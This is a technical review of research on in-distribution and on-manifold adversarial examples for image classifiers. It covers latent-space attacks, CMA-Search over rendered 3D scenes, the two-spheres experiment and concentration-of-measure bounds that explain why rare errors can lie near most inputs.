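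The decoder $\mathrm{dec}$ generates every candidate, so the search is limited to images it can produce. For FONTS, the decoder was the program that created the data. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces), Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder network for each class, so that an altered 8 would come from a decoder trained only on 8s.

The attack found errors on all four datasets, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes made visual sense, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. They usually altered the pixels more than ordinary adversarial changes do, but the images still looked close to the originals. On FONTS, where the decoder is exact, the adversarial examples are fully in-distribution. On the faces, most were not very realistic.

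Stutz and colleagues then compared these errors with test error. They trained five networks for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, both test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell. This relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoders matched the data less well. The success rate of the ordinary pixel attack hardly depended on test error, except for adversarially trained networks.

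"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". This is right in the sense that any error the data source could produce belongs to the error set $E$. But the success rate of a latent attack, unlike test error, depends on how many inputs have a member of $E$ nearby. The correlation between the two is therefore an experimental finding about the networks and datasets tested and doesn't follow from the definitions.

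The researchers also trained networks on the pictures found by the latent attack, which they call on-manifold adversarial training. On FONTS it lowered test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and diminished further on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, as the decoders became less faithful. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues could recover the benefit without a decoder by searching for the worst combination of shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each image. This worked better than applying these transformations at random.

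On-manifold training worked only when the altered images still belonged to their original class. When a single decoder served all the classes, even a smaller latent budget of 0.1 let some images cross into another class, and training on them with their old labels gave slightly higher test error than normal training. Even when on-manifold training worked, it did not change robustness against pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training raised that robustness, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the model also having to learn to resist noise patterns that never occur in the data.

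### Measuring the difference with exact labels

Kindermans and Staats point out that giving each class its own decoder treats the classes as separate surfaces, although a handwritten 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable. If the surfaces never meet, nobody can measure how close an error lies to the true boundary between the classes.

Squiggles is a dataset of images of curves that either cross themselves or don't. In the version studied most, 1,200 latent numbers determine each curve and a geometrical calculation gives the correct label, so the label can be recomputed after any movement through latent space. A network trained on 66 million such images, each 60 pixels square, classified 98.75% of test images correctly.

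An ordinary attack in pixel space, with changes of length 0.15 that are very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats tried attacks in latent space with nine different budgets, and the most damaging still left 94.8% accuracy. The error rate fell from about 87% to about 5%, which is the basis for their claim that confining the attack to the manifold removes 90% of adversarial errors.

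That percentage does not compare like with like, because distances between latent vectors and distances between images are in different units. Trying nine latent budgets reduces this problem, because a larger budget did not help the attacker. Large movements often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The attack was also limited because the label calculation supplies no gradient to steer the search away from the true boundary. A search designed to avoid crossing that boundary might find more errors.

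Most of the remaining errors were ones people would forgive. Only 6% of ordinary test images lay within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the boundary than typical images but farther from it than typical test errors. A few were well away from it, and Kindermans and Staats accept that these may be truly adversarial.

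In another experiment, Kindermans and Staats changed the distribution by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. The noise was as strong as in the density example above, with a typical length of 4.8 compared with 0.15 for the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Those images are now in-distribution by the support and density readings, and the network still gets about 7% of them wrong. But random noise would practically never produce a picture so close to a clean original, let alone the one the attacker chose. The attack was much more damaging than a random change of the same length, which is equally likely under the noise.

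The defence was also harder to maintain on larger images. At 120 by 120 pixels, the network's accuracy was 98.62% under the most effective latent attack. With noise training, its accuracy was 88.52% under a pixel attack of length 0.30, which gives the same change per pixel as 0.15 did before.

### Robustness in one sense does not bring the other

If the two kinds of error lie in different directions, a network could learn to resist one and remain open to the other. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tested this with learned generators on real datasets. They trained networks on pixel attacks, on latent attacks or on both. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

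| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks, and training on latent attacks gave none against pixel attacks. Consistent with this, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* found that adversarial training pushed unconstrained errors much farther away but in-distribution errors only slightly. Training on both kinds of attack preserved most of the gains from each, and on MNIST the network kept about 96% accuracy under either attack.

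Xiao and colleagues go further and claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary pixel attacks. Their results support this for adversarially trained networks, but not for every normally trained one. The pixel attack was clearly stronger on the normally trained MNIST network, and both attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero on ImageNet. The latent attacks also don't limit how much the image can change, so a successful attack may be plainly visible.

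To compare attacks of equal size, Xiao and colleagues replaced the generator with a cruder approximation. They calculated the directions in which the training images of each class vary most, and treated these as lying along the manifold. Changes confined to the top 500 of 3,072 directions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, while changes of the same size in the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. An unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%. For attacks restricted to 1,000 directions on an adversarially trained network, they report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%, but in the text they attribute the lower figure to the bottom directions, which contradicts their conclusion. A flat space like this also contains many images unlike any real photograph, so staying within it is only weak evidence of being in-distribution.

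Training on latent attacks did not reliably improve ordinary accuracy either. Accuracy rose from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet but fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10. The gains that Stutz and colleagues found on FONTS therefore don't automatically carry over to a learned generator.

### Which adversarial examples qualify

For artificial data with a known generator, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images is fairly sharp. Nearly all images from an ordinary pixel attack are out of distribution, because no setting of the generator produces them. Errors that a latent search finds are in-distribution if the decoder is exact and the true label is unchanged. FONTS and Squiggles both contain such errors.

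An error found with a learned generator is only a candidate in-distribution adversarial example. Someone must still check that the true data distribution could produce the image and that its correct label hasn't changed. The faces in CelebA show how often images can fail the first check.

A misclassified test photograph is clearly in-distribution, however odd it looks, because it came from the data source. It is also an in-distribution adversarial example if a correctly classified photograph of the same thing lies close to it, as might happen with two successive frames of a video. The familiar photograph with a faint layer of computed noise is less clearly in-distribution. It probably lies off the manifold, but real cameras produce noise too, and nobody can prove that a sensor could never record that exact pattern, though the chance is minute. Its status may also change with the training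 data, since adding noise to the training images can bring the same picture inside the distribution.

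## Searching for errors inside a known training distribution

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, searched for errors in two tasks where they controlled the program that generated the data, so an error on any input within the program's range was in-distribution. In the simpler task, the inputs were lists of numbers from two widely separated classes. In the other, a graphics program made pictures of objects such as chairs and guitars.

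Networks often fail on pictures with a slight rotation, shift or change of colour. This is commonly attributed to dataset bias, meaning that the training photographs contain too few such views, so the altered picture effectively comes from a different distribution. Madan and colleagues tested this explanation by sampling their training pictures evenly over all the camera positions and lighting arrangements that the networks would later face. If dataset bias were the whole explanation, this sampling should have eliminated the errors near correctly classified pictures.

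### How CMA-Search works

The search method, CMA-Search, adapts a general optimisation technique called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It changes the generator's settings, such as the position of the camera, and leaves the pixels to the generator. It also needs no gradients. Madan and colleagues had tried following gradients back through the graphics program, but this struggled to find errors, which they put down to the small number of settings. For pictures, the search runs as follows:

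1. Take the settings $x_0$ of a picture that the network labels correctly. Centre a Gaussian cloud of possible settings on it, with mean $\mu = x_0$ and a covariance matrix $C$ that spreads the cloud equally in every direction.
2. Draw a batch of new settings from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, C)$, render a picture from each and run the network on it.
3. If the network mislabels any of these pictures, stop and return that picture.
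4. Otherwise, rank the pictures by the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and keep those with the lowest.
5. Move $\mu$ towards the settings of the pictures kept, and reshape $C$ so that the cloud stretches in the directions that lowered the probability most. Then draw a new batch.

The search can use only settings within the training range. According to Madan and colleagues, earlier searches over camera angles and lighting lacked this restriction, so the errors those searches found could have been out of distribution. Rendering is slow, so the search for pictures stops after 15 rounds if it has found no error, while the search for lists of numbers can run for 1,500.

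The attack rate is the share of correctly classified starting points from which the search finds an error. Unlike one minus the usual robust accuracy, it leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong. The search also has no perturbation budget. It starts close to the original input and spreads out as needed, and the researchers measure the distance afterwards, so a high attack rate doesn't by itself show that the errors are close to the originals.

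### Two classes with a wide gap between them

In the simpler task, each input is a list of $N$ numbers, drawn independently and evenly from one of two ranges:

$$x_i \sim \mathrm{Unif}(-10, 10) \;\text{ for class 0}, \qquad x_i \sim \mathrm{Unif}(20, 40) \;\text{ for class 1}.$$

No number in either class falls between 10 and 20, so a person who knew the rule could classify any input from a single number. Madan and colleagues trained small five-layer networks on this task and, with two exceptions, attacked only networks that classified more than 99% of new inputs correctly.

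The attack rate stayed near 1.0 until the training set reached a critical size. Below that size, the search could start from almost any correctly classified input and reach an error without leaving the distribution. The critical size was almost 100 times larger for inputs of 100 numbers than for inputs of 20. For inputs of 500 numbers, even 10 million training examples were not enough to reach it.

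Madan and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the number of dimensions, but a hundredfold rise for a fivefold increase in dimensions also fits a power law in which the critical size grows roughly as the cube of the dimension. Going from 100 to 500 dimensions would require about 100 times as much data under the power law and about ten billion times as much under exponential growth. The failure at 10 million examples is compatible with both.

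The researchers then tried to remove the errors by training on them. They added 20,000 errors found by CMA-Search to 100,000 ordinary training examples, but the attack rate remained at 1.0. This is a weak version of adversarial training, because the errors were collected once, from an earlier network, and not from the network being trained.

The starting weights made far more difference. Among the networks trained on 100,000 inputs of 20 numbers each, Madan and colleagues identified one that resisted the search, then retrained it, changing either the training set or the starting weights. The average attack rate was 0.08 with a freshly drawn training set and the same starting weights, and 0.99 with the original training set and new starting weights. So 100,000 inputs were enough to train a network in which the search found few errors, but training from other starting weights almost never produced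 one.

### Whether the true boundary explains the errors

In a preprint of this work, Madan and colleagues attributed in-distribution errors mainly to the ground-truth boundary, where the correct label changes. They hypothesised that errors occur near this boundary because random training examples seldom land there. In higher-dimensional data, the label can change in many more places, and each random example is less likely to be near one, so a network needs far more examples to learn them all.

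Random examples can indeed miss errors in the toy task. When each input has 20 numbers, the average of a class 0 input is usually close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and fewer than one input in 10,000 averages more than 5. But the class also includes inputs that average nearly 10. A network that drew its boundary at an average of 5 would score above 99.99% on a random test and still misclassify every class 0 input above that boundary. With 100 numbers per input, a random class 0 example would practically never average more than 5.

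This doesn't explain why a network would put its boundary at 5, when a boundary anywhere between 10 and 20 would classify every input correctly. The classes in the toy distribution don't touch, so the correct label changes only in the gap between them, where there are no inputs. Even the closest inputs from the two classes differ by at least 10 in every number, which is half the width of either range.

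Choosing the class whose centre is nearer to the input solves the task with very little data. The centre of class 0 is 0 in every place and the centre of class 1 is 30, so an input is closer to the first centre exactly when its numbers average less than 15. Every input in class 0 averages at most 10 and every input in class 1 averages at least 20, so the rule is right everywhere in the distribution. Centres estimated from ten examples of each class would almost certainly work too, and they become more reliable as the inputs get longer, because errors in the estimates tend to cancel out. The need for millions of examples therefore comes from the networks and their training rather than from the difficulty of the task.

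The two exceptions to the 99% accuracy requirement support this. Networks trained on 1,000 examples with inputs of 100 or 500 numbers did not reach 99%, which Madan and colleagues attributed to the small training set. But the nearest-centre rule would make no errors with the same examples.

The rival explanation is that the boundary is under-regularised. Many different boundaries fit the training examples, and nothing in the training pushes the network towards one that stays far from both classes. This explains why new starting weights could raise the attack rate from near zero to 0.99. The task and the amount of data had not changed, so neither can account for the difference.

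The training schedule may also have contributed. Madan and colleagues trained every toy network for 100 passes through its data, in batches of up to 64,000 examples. A network with 50,000 examples received 100 updates, one with 100,000 received 200, and one with 10 million received about 15,700. Networks with larger training sets were thus trained for longer, so the apparent critical size could partly be a critical number of updates. A network that has had only 200 updates may still depend heavily on its starting weights. Madan and colleagues report that changing the number of layers or neurons had no effect on the trends. Training all the networks for the same number of updates would show how much of the benefit came from the data.

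Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, also attribute adversarial examples to incomplete training, but in directions that lead off the data manifold. Their theory doesn't directly cover the toy task, which has no such directions because its data fill a region with as many dimensions as the input. The paper still offers a related reason to examine the training procedure. Haldar et al. found that batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, suppressed the robustness gains they otherwise observed. They connect this to batch normalisation favouring a boundary that doesn't leave the widest possible margin between the classes.

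The abstract of the published 2025 paper argues against dataset bias as an explanation and doesn't mention the ground-truth boundary. The toy results support that narrower claim because the training and test inputs came from exactly the same distribution.

### Rendered objects

For the picture task, Madan and colleagues took 40 models in each of 11 categories from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D objects. They rendered each model 1,000 times, producing 440,000 pictures. Every object had the same plain material and every picture had the same background, so a network could not use texture or scenery to identify the category.

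Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up and one for the width of its view. Another 11 describe each light's position, direction, size and colour, and each picture has one to four lights. The program draws these settings at random, regardless of the object's category.

Sampling the settings evenly removes bias but leaves gaps. With one light, a picture depends on 21 settings. Dividing each setting's range in half gives about two million combinations, but the training set has only 1,000 pictures of each object. Many settings make little difference to what the object looks like, so the real coverage is better than this suggests, but an in-distribution view can still be unlike any in the training set.

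*Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported each network's ordinary accuracy on new views of the training objects. The table combines these figures with later results for the search. The ResNet18 networks have a standard convolutional design, and one of them was pretrained on other pictures. The next two are designed to be less sensitive to sideways shifts of the picture. ViT and DeiT are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together.

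| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Attack rate, camera | Mean camera change | Attack rate, lighting | Mean lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
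| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The changes are percentages of the settings' range. Madan and colleagues say in the abstract that the search finds a failure in "over 71%" of cases when it moves the camera. This holds for ResNet18 and the transformers, but the other three convolutional networks had attack rates between 45% and 58%. The lighting result changed between versions too, from 33% in 2021 to 42%.

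These percentages are also less precise than they look. Madan and colleagues used 20 starting pictures for each measurement and averaged over ten repeats. The statistical uncertainty in the 71% is about three percentage points either way if every repeat used new pictures, or about ten if the repeats used the same 20. Small differences between networks therefore mean little, but the gap between the transformers and the best convolutional networks is too large to be due to sampling chance.

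The truly shift-invariant network is guaranteed by design to give the same answer when the picture shifts horizontally or vertically. The search still succeeded in 53% of cases by moving the camera, which also changes the visible shape of the object, so sensitivity to these shifts cannot be the only cause. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified pictures and found no clear pattern, whereas people have more trouble with unusual angles and upside-down objects.

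The ground-truth boundary has even less to do with these errors than with those in the toy task. Moving the camera or the lights cannot turn a chair into a table, so the object's category stays the same throughout the search. Some views may still be ambiguous. A table seen from directly above can look much like a stool, and confusing the two may be excusable. Establishing that such a picture lies near the true boundary would require knowing which views of different objects look alike, and Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between object categories is hard to define.

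### How surprising the nearby errors are

The object classifiers misclassified between 18% and 42% of random views of objects they had trained on, so a correctly classified view would often have an error nearby. The original puzzle concerns networks with a low test error, so these classifiers are not a clear case of it.

In a simplified case, a camera circles an object and the network mislabels a quarter of the views, as ResNet18 did. If the mislabelled views form ten equal stretches spaced evenly around the circle, each stretch of correct views between them covers 7.5% of the circle. The average correct view is then less than 1.9% of the circle away from an error, about the size of the camera changes in the table. The match is partly luck, because the real camera can move in more directions and the errors need not form neat stretches. But when a network is wrong on a quarter of views, a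 modest number of separate patches of error is enough to produce distances like these.

The attack rates are also closely related to ordinary accuracy. The anti-aliased network was the most accurate and had the lowest attack rate for camera changes, and the truly shift-invariant network came second on both measures. The three transformers were the least accurate and had the highest attack rates. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that errors on the manifold become harder to find as test error falls. A useful control would be to move the camera by the same distance in random directions. If that often caused errors too, the search would mainly be finding errors already reflected in the high test error.

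The Squiggles experiment by Kindermans and Staats tested a far more accurate network. Their strongest search through the generator's settings made it fail on only about 4% of the images it had classified correctly. The comparison is loose because the search method and the task were different, but nearby in-distribution errors were uncommon in this image task with a known generator.

Neither experiment by Madan and colleagues tested a network with very low test error on recognisable pictures. The toy networks had very low test error, but their inputs are lists of numbers that nobody looks at, and the object classifiers, which did work on recognisable pictures, had high test error.

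### How small the camera changes are

The distances in the table compare scene settings, and a small change in a setting can change the image a lot. The camera's distance from the centre of the scene varies from 0.5 to 8 units, so each of its coordinates can range over 16 units. If the percentages are based on this range, a change of 1.83% is about 0.29 units. That would move a camera 8 units away only about two degrees around the object. For a camera 0.5 units away, it is more than half the distance to the centre, which anyone would notice.

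The examples that Madan and colleagues printed in 2021 vary in the same way. In one pair, the camera moves about 1.5 degrees around the object, backs away by about 4% and turns by about 3 degrees. In another, it moves about 12 degrees around the object. A viewer comparing each pair side by side would probably notice the change but would have no reason to name the object differently. These pictures can still count as adversarial examples, but calling the changes imperceptible would require a test with people.

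*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes one way to run such a test. Its search also uses CMA-ES, but a person looks at each batch of candidates and picks those that seem closest to the original. CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, so human judgement can replace a numerical distance. On handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, about ten questions to a participant were enough to find a misclassified image. The same procedure would work on rendered objects, with people judging how far apart two views look. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a general framework for having people evaluate adversarial images made without a limit on pixel changes.

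People could also label the rendered pictures. If they too failed on a quarter of the random views, perhaps because the camera was too close or the angle hid the object's shape, many of the networks' errors could be explained by how hard the pictures are to recognise. If people were nearly always right, the high error rates would be a failure of the networks.

### From rendered objects to photographs

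Because a program can't change the camera settings of an existing photograph, Madan and colleagues applied the search to ImageNet using a model that estimates how a scene would look if the camera moved slightly. The model separates a single photograph into layers at different depths and shifts them. It can move the camera in three directions but cannot change the lighting or the width of the view. The search found small changes of perspective that fooled both CLIP and a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

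The layer model was not trained on ImageNet and sometimes produced blurry pictures, which the researchers left out. The remaining pictures could still contain subtler distortions, and an error might come from these rather than from the change of viewpoint. Running each photograph through the model without moving the camera would help separate the two causes. Madan and colleagues accept that these images are only approximately in-distribution. The claim is even weaker for CLIP, which was trained on a different collection of pictures and captions, so an image typical of ImageNet isn't necessarily typical of CLIP's training data.

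The published version reports that the findings also extend to Co3D, a collection of videos filmed around everyday objects. Such data can avoid the problem of artificial views, because neighbouring video frames all come from a real camera. These frames are in-distribution for a network trained on videos made in the same way, but not necessarily for one trained on ImageNet, where photographers mostly chose a single good view of each object.

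## Why a small error rate can put an error near every input

The classifiers of rendered objects made many mistakes, so it is no surprise that a correctly classified view often had an error close by. A network that almost never errs needs another explanation. One candidate is geometrical and rests on concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions in which any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all points. The argument has three premises:

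1. The data distribution is concentrated in this sense.
2. The model misclassifies a set of inputs whose probability is not negligible.
3. The distance from that set to almost every other input is too short for people to notice.

If all three hold, most inputs have an imperceptible in-distribution error nearby. This is true regardless of the model's design or training, because the argument depends on the model only through the probability of its error set.

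The error rate needed to put an error near almost every input depends on the distribution, and in high dimensions it can be far too small to measure. A nearby error is an adversarial example only if it has the same true label as the original input, so concentration has to hold within each class, not just across the data as a whole.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial task with two classes. Each class is spread evenly over its own sphere in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre but radii of 1 and 1.3, so the correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, each used once. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

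Their attack was projected gradient descent, except that after every step they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on its own sphere. The altered point therefore kept its true label and was one that the data source could have produced. The search ran for up to 1,000 steps and stopped at the first error. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the average distance to the error it found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So a typical point had an error much closer to it than any other data point, although 20 million random draws had found no errors.

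This distance is small only compared with the gaps between data points. Every point on the inner sphere has length 1, so the change is 18% of the point's length. Nobody looks at such points to judge whether the change is noticeable.

The errors appeared only in high dimensions. With two dimensions and 100 training points, the same kind of network made no errors on the data. Gilmer and colleagues also tried ten values from 10 to 100 dimensions. Below 100, the attack eventually stopped finding errors during training, though a failed search doesn't prove there were none. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

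Two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space show why random testing missed the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the spheres appeared as two circles, and the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between them. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Random points almost never have much of their length along such directions.

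### Deriving the distance from a cap

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$ over the sphere. A random point's coordinate in any fixed direction therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.045 when $n$ is 500, and its distribution is close to a normal curve. Whichever direction we call north, nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

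Now imagine placing errors with total probability $\mu(E)$ on the inner sphere so that the average point is as far from them as possible. An isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the shape that gains least when it expands by a given distance, shows that the best arrangement is a single cap around a pole. The edge of the cap must be at the height $h$ that leaves a probability of $\mu(E)$ above it:

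$$\Pr\left[N(0, 1/n) > h\right] = \mu(E), \quad \text{so} \quad h = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A typical point sits near the equator, at a height of about 0. A short move from there towards the pole raises the height by almost exactly the length of the move, so the typical point is about $h$ away from the cap. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer on average, which gives an approximate upper bound for every model:

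$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

(Gilmer and colleagues include an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in their proof sketch but omit it from the curve they plot. The version without it is more accurate near the equator, and it closely matched the distances they measured from a million random points to actual caps.)

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\sqrt{500}$ is 22.4, so the average distance to an error is at most about 0.10. On an ordinary globe, by contrast, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way from the plane of the equator to the pole, and a point on the equator is 1.27 radii from the cap.

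Doubling the distance to the nearest error, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires 4.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. That is about 6,000 times lower than 1%. If the error rate stayed at 1% but there were 50,000 dimensions instead of 500, the distance would fall to 0.01.

A real network's errors could still lie much closer to its inputs than the bound requires. To check, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured error rates and distances to the nearest error at several stages of training. The distances were always close to the bound, both for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and for much simpler ones. On this task, the errors could not have been much farther away unless the networks made fewer of them.

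That comparison covers only networks whose errors were common enough to count in a million random draws. The bound fits the network that made no errors in 20 million draws less closely. If that network's true error rate on the inner sphere were 3 in 10 million, about the highest plausible rate after 10 million draws from that sphere without an error, the bound would be 0.22, and a lower rate would raise it. The attack found errors at 0.18, closer than the theorem requires, so something about this network must also have contributed.

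The same geometry also puts most errors near correctly classified points. At an error rate of 1%, those points make up 99% of the sphere, and at least 97% of the errors must lie within 0.05 of one. Gilmer and colleagues infer that adversarial examples are not a special class, and that there is no hope of finding a feature that marks them as the result of tampering. The geometry does suggest that they need not differ from the network's other errors, but errors can still be detectable. On the spheres, comparing the network's answer with the point's distance from the origin would reveal every error.

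### How most of a network can be wrong without visible errors

To see how errors can be so rare and still so close, Gilmer and colleagues studied a network simple enough to analyse completely. The quadratic network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the input $x$ into new coordinates $z$, its output is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

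and it assigns a point to the outer sphere if this is positive. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed along each axis by the coefficient $\alpha_i$. The network makes no errors on the data exactly when every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. A coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

The perfect network mentioned earlier was trained on new points throughout, 50 million in all, and every one of its coefficients ended up in the allowed range. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range, so errors did exist.

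The paper gives two different counts of wrong coefficients. The main text reports 325 wrong out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, while a figure caption reports 394 and $10^{-11}$. A later passage mentions an error rate of $10^{-11}$ with 80% of the coefficients wrong, which agrees with the caption, since 394 is 79% of 500 and 325 is only 65%. The figures may come from two separately trained networks. In both cases, most of the coefficients were wrong and random testing would practically never have revealed it.

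Suppose, for example, that 250 of the coefficients are 1.3 and the other 250 are 0.3, so that all of them are outside the allowed range. For a point on the inner sphere, let $w$ be the share of its squared length that lies along the first 250 axes. The sum in the formula is then $0.3 + w$, and the network errs only if $w$ exceeds 0.7. For a random point, $w$ is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and it exceeds 0.7 roughly twice in 100 billion draws. Yet rotating a typical point by less than 12 degrees, which moves it only 0.21, raises $w$ to 0.7. A random point spreads its length over hundreds of coordinates, so the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can remove this offset by shifting length from the axes with low coefficients to those with high ones.

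Gilmer and colleagues also started a quadratic network with parameters that produced no errors and continued to train it. The average loss fell, but the worst loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if its decision boundary shifts so that it misclassifies rare ones.

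A network too small to solve the task can still appear perfect in testing. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network needs 2,000 hidden units to avoid all errors, but one with 1,000 had estimated error rates of only $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer. These estimates use a normal approximation that is unreliable for such rare events, but even if the true rates were 100 times higher, the errors would be very hard to find by random testing.

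### Beyond the sphere

The cap argument depends on knowing the best shape for the error set, which mathematicians have worked out for only a few distributions. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument doesn't need it. Let $E_b$ be the set of all points within a distance $b$ of a set $E$. The concentration function

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge 1/2\}$$

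is the largest probability that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of the distribution. In a concentrated distribution, it falls quickly as $b$ grows.

If a model's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. To see why, suppose that inputs farther than $b_1$ from every error make up at least half of the distribution. Then all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the distribution lies within $b_1$ of these inputs. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error lies within $b_1$ of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption. Because more than half of the distribution lies within $b_1$ of an error, all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of it lies within $b_1 + b_2$ of one.

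The distances are short in what mathematicians call a normal Lévy family. This is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension $n$, for which

$$\alpha_n(b) \le k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$$

with fixed constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. For a model with error rate $\varepsilon$, all but a share $\gamma$ of the inputs then have an error within roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)}{k_2 n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}{k_2 n}}.$$

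Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error rate enters only through the square root of a logarithm, so making errors much rarer moves them only a little farther away, as on the sphere. Such families include evenly spread points on a sphere, Gaussian noise with independent coordinates, strings of random bits, random rotations and random orderings of a list. Another large group is product distributions, where all coordinates are independent and distance is the number of coordinates changed.

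Knowing the best shape still gives tighter bounds. For strings of $n$ random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that a classifier with a 1% error rate has an error within about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bit flips of half of all inputs, and within about $2.34\sqrt{n}$ flips of 99% of them. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips. The inequality for product distributions used by Mahloujifar and colleagues gives 230 flips instead of 117 for half of all inputs, but it holds for every distribution with independent coordinates.

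These theorems apply to any set of errors, including the set of errors that the data source could produce. The nearby error is then in-distribution in the sense that it belongs to the support, but it may have a different true label from the original input. In the two-spheres example, each sphere is concentrated, but the pair is not, because points on different spheres are at least 0.3 apart. If a model's errors were all on the outer sphere, points on the inner sphere would have no error closer than that.

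To exploit a nearby error, an attacker also has to find it, which is usually possible when inputs come from a product distribution, meaning that their coordinates are independent. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks for this case whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of coordinates. They work against any model whose error rate is at least one over some fixed power of that number. The result doesn't apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are not independent.

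### When the answer changes but may not be wrong

A different group of theorems concerns how close an input is to another for which the classifier gives a different answer, and it makes no difference whether either answer is correct. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves one for images that a generator $g$ makes from $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. If no label covers more than half of the images, every classifier satisfies

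$$\Pr\left[r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta\right] \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)},$$

where $r_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the smallest change that gives another generated image with a different answer.

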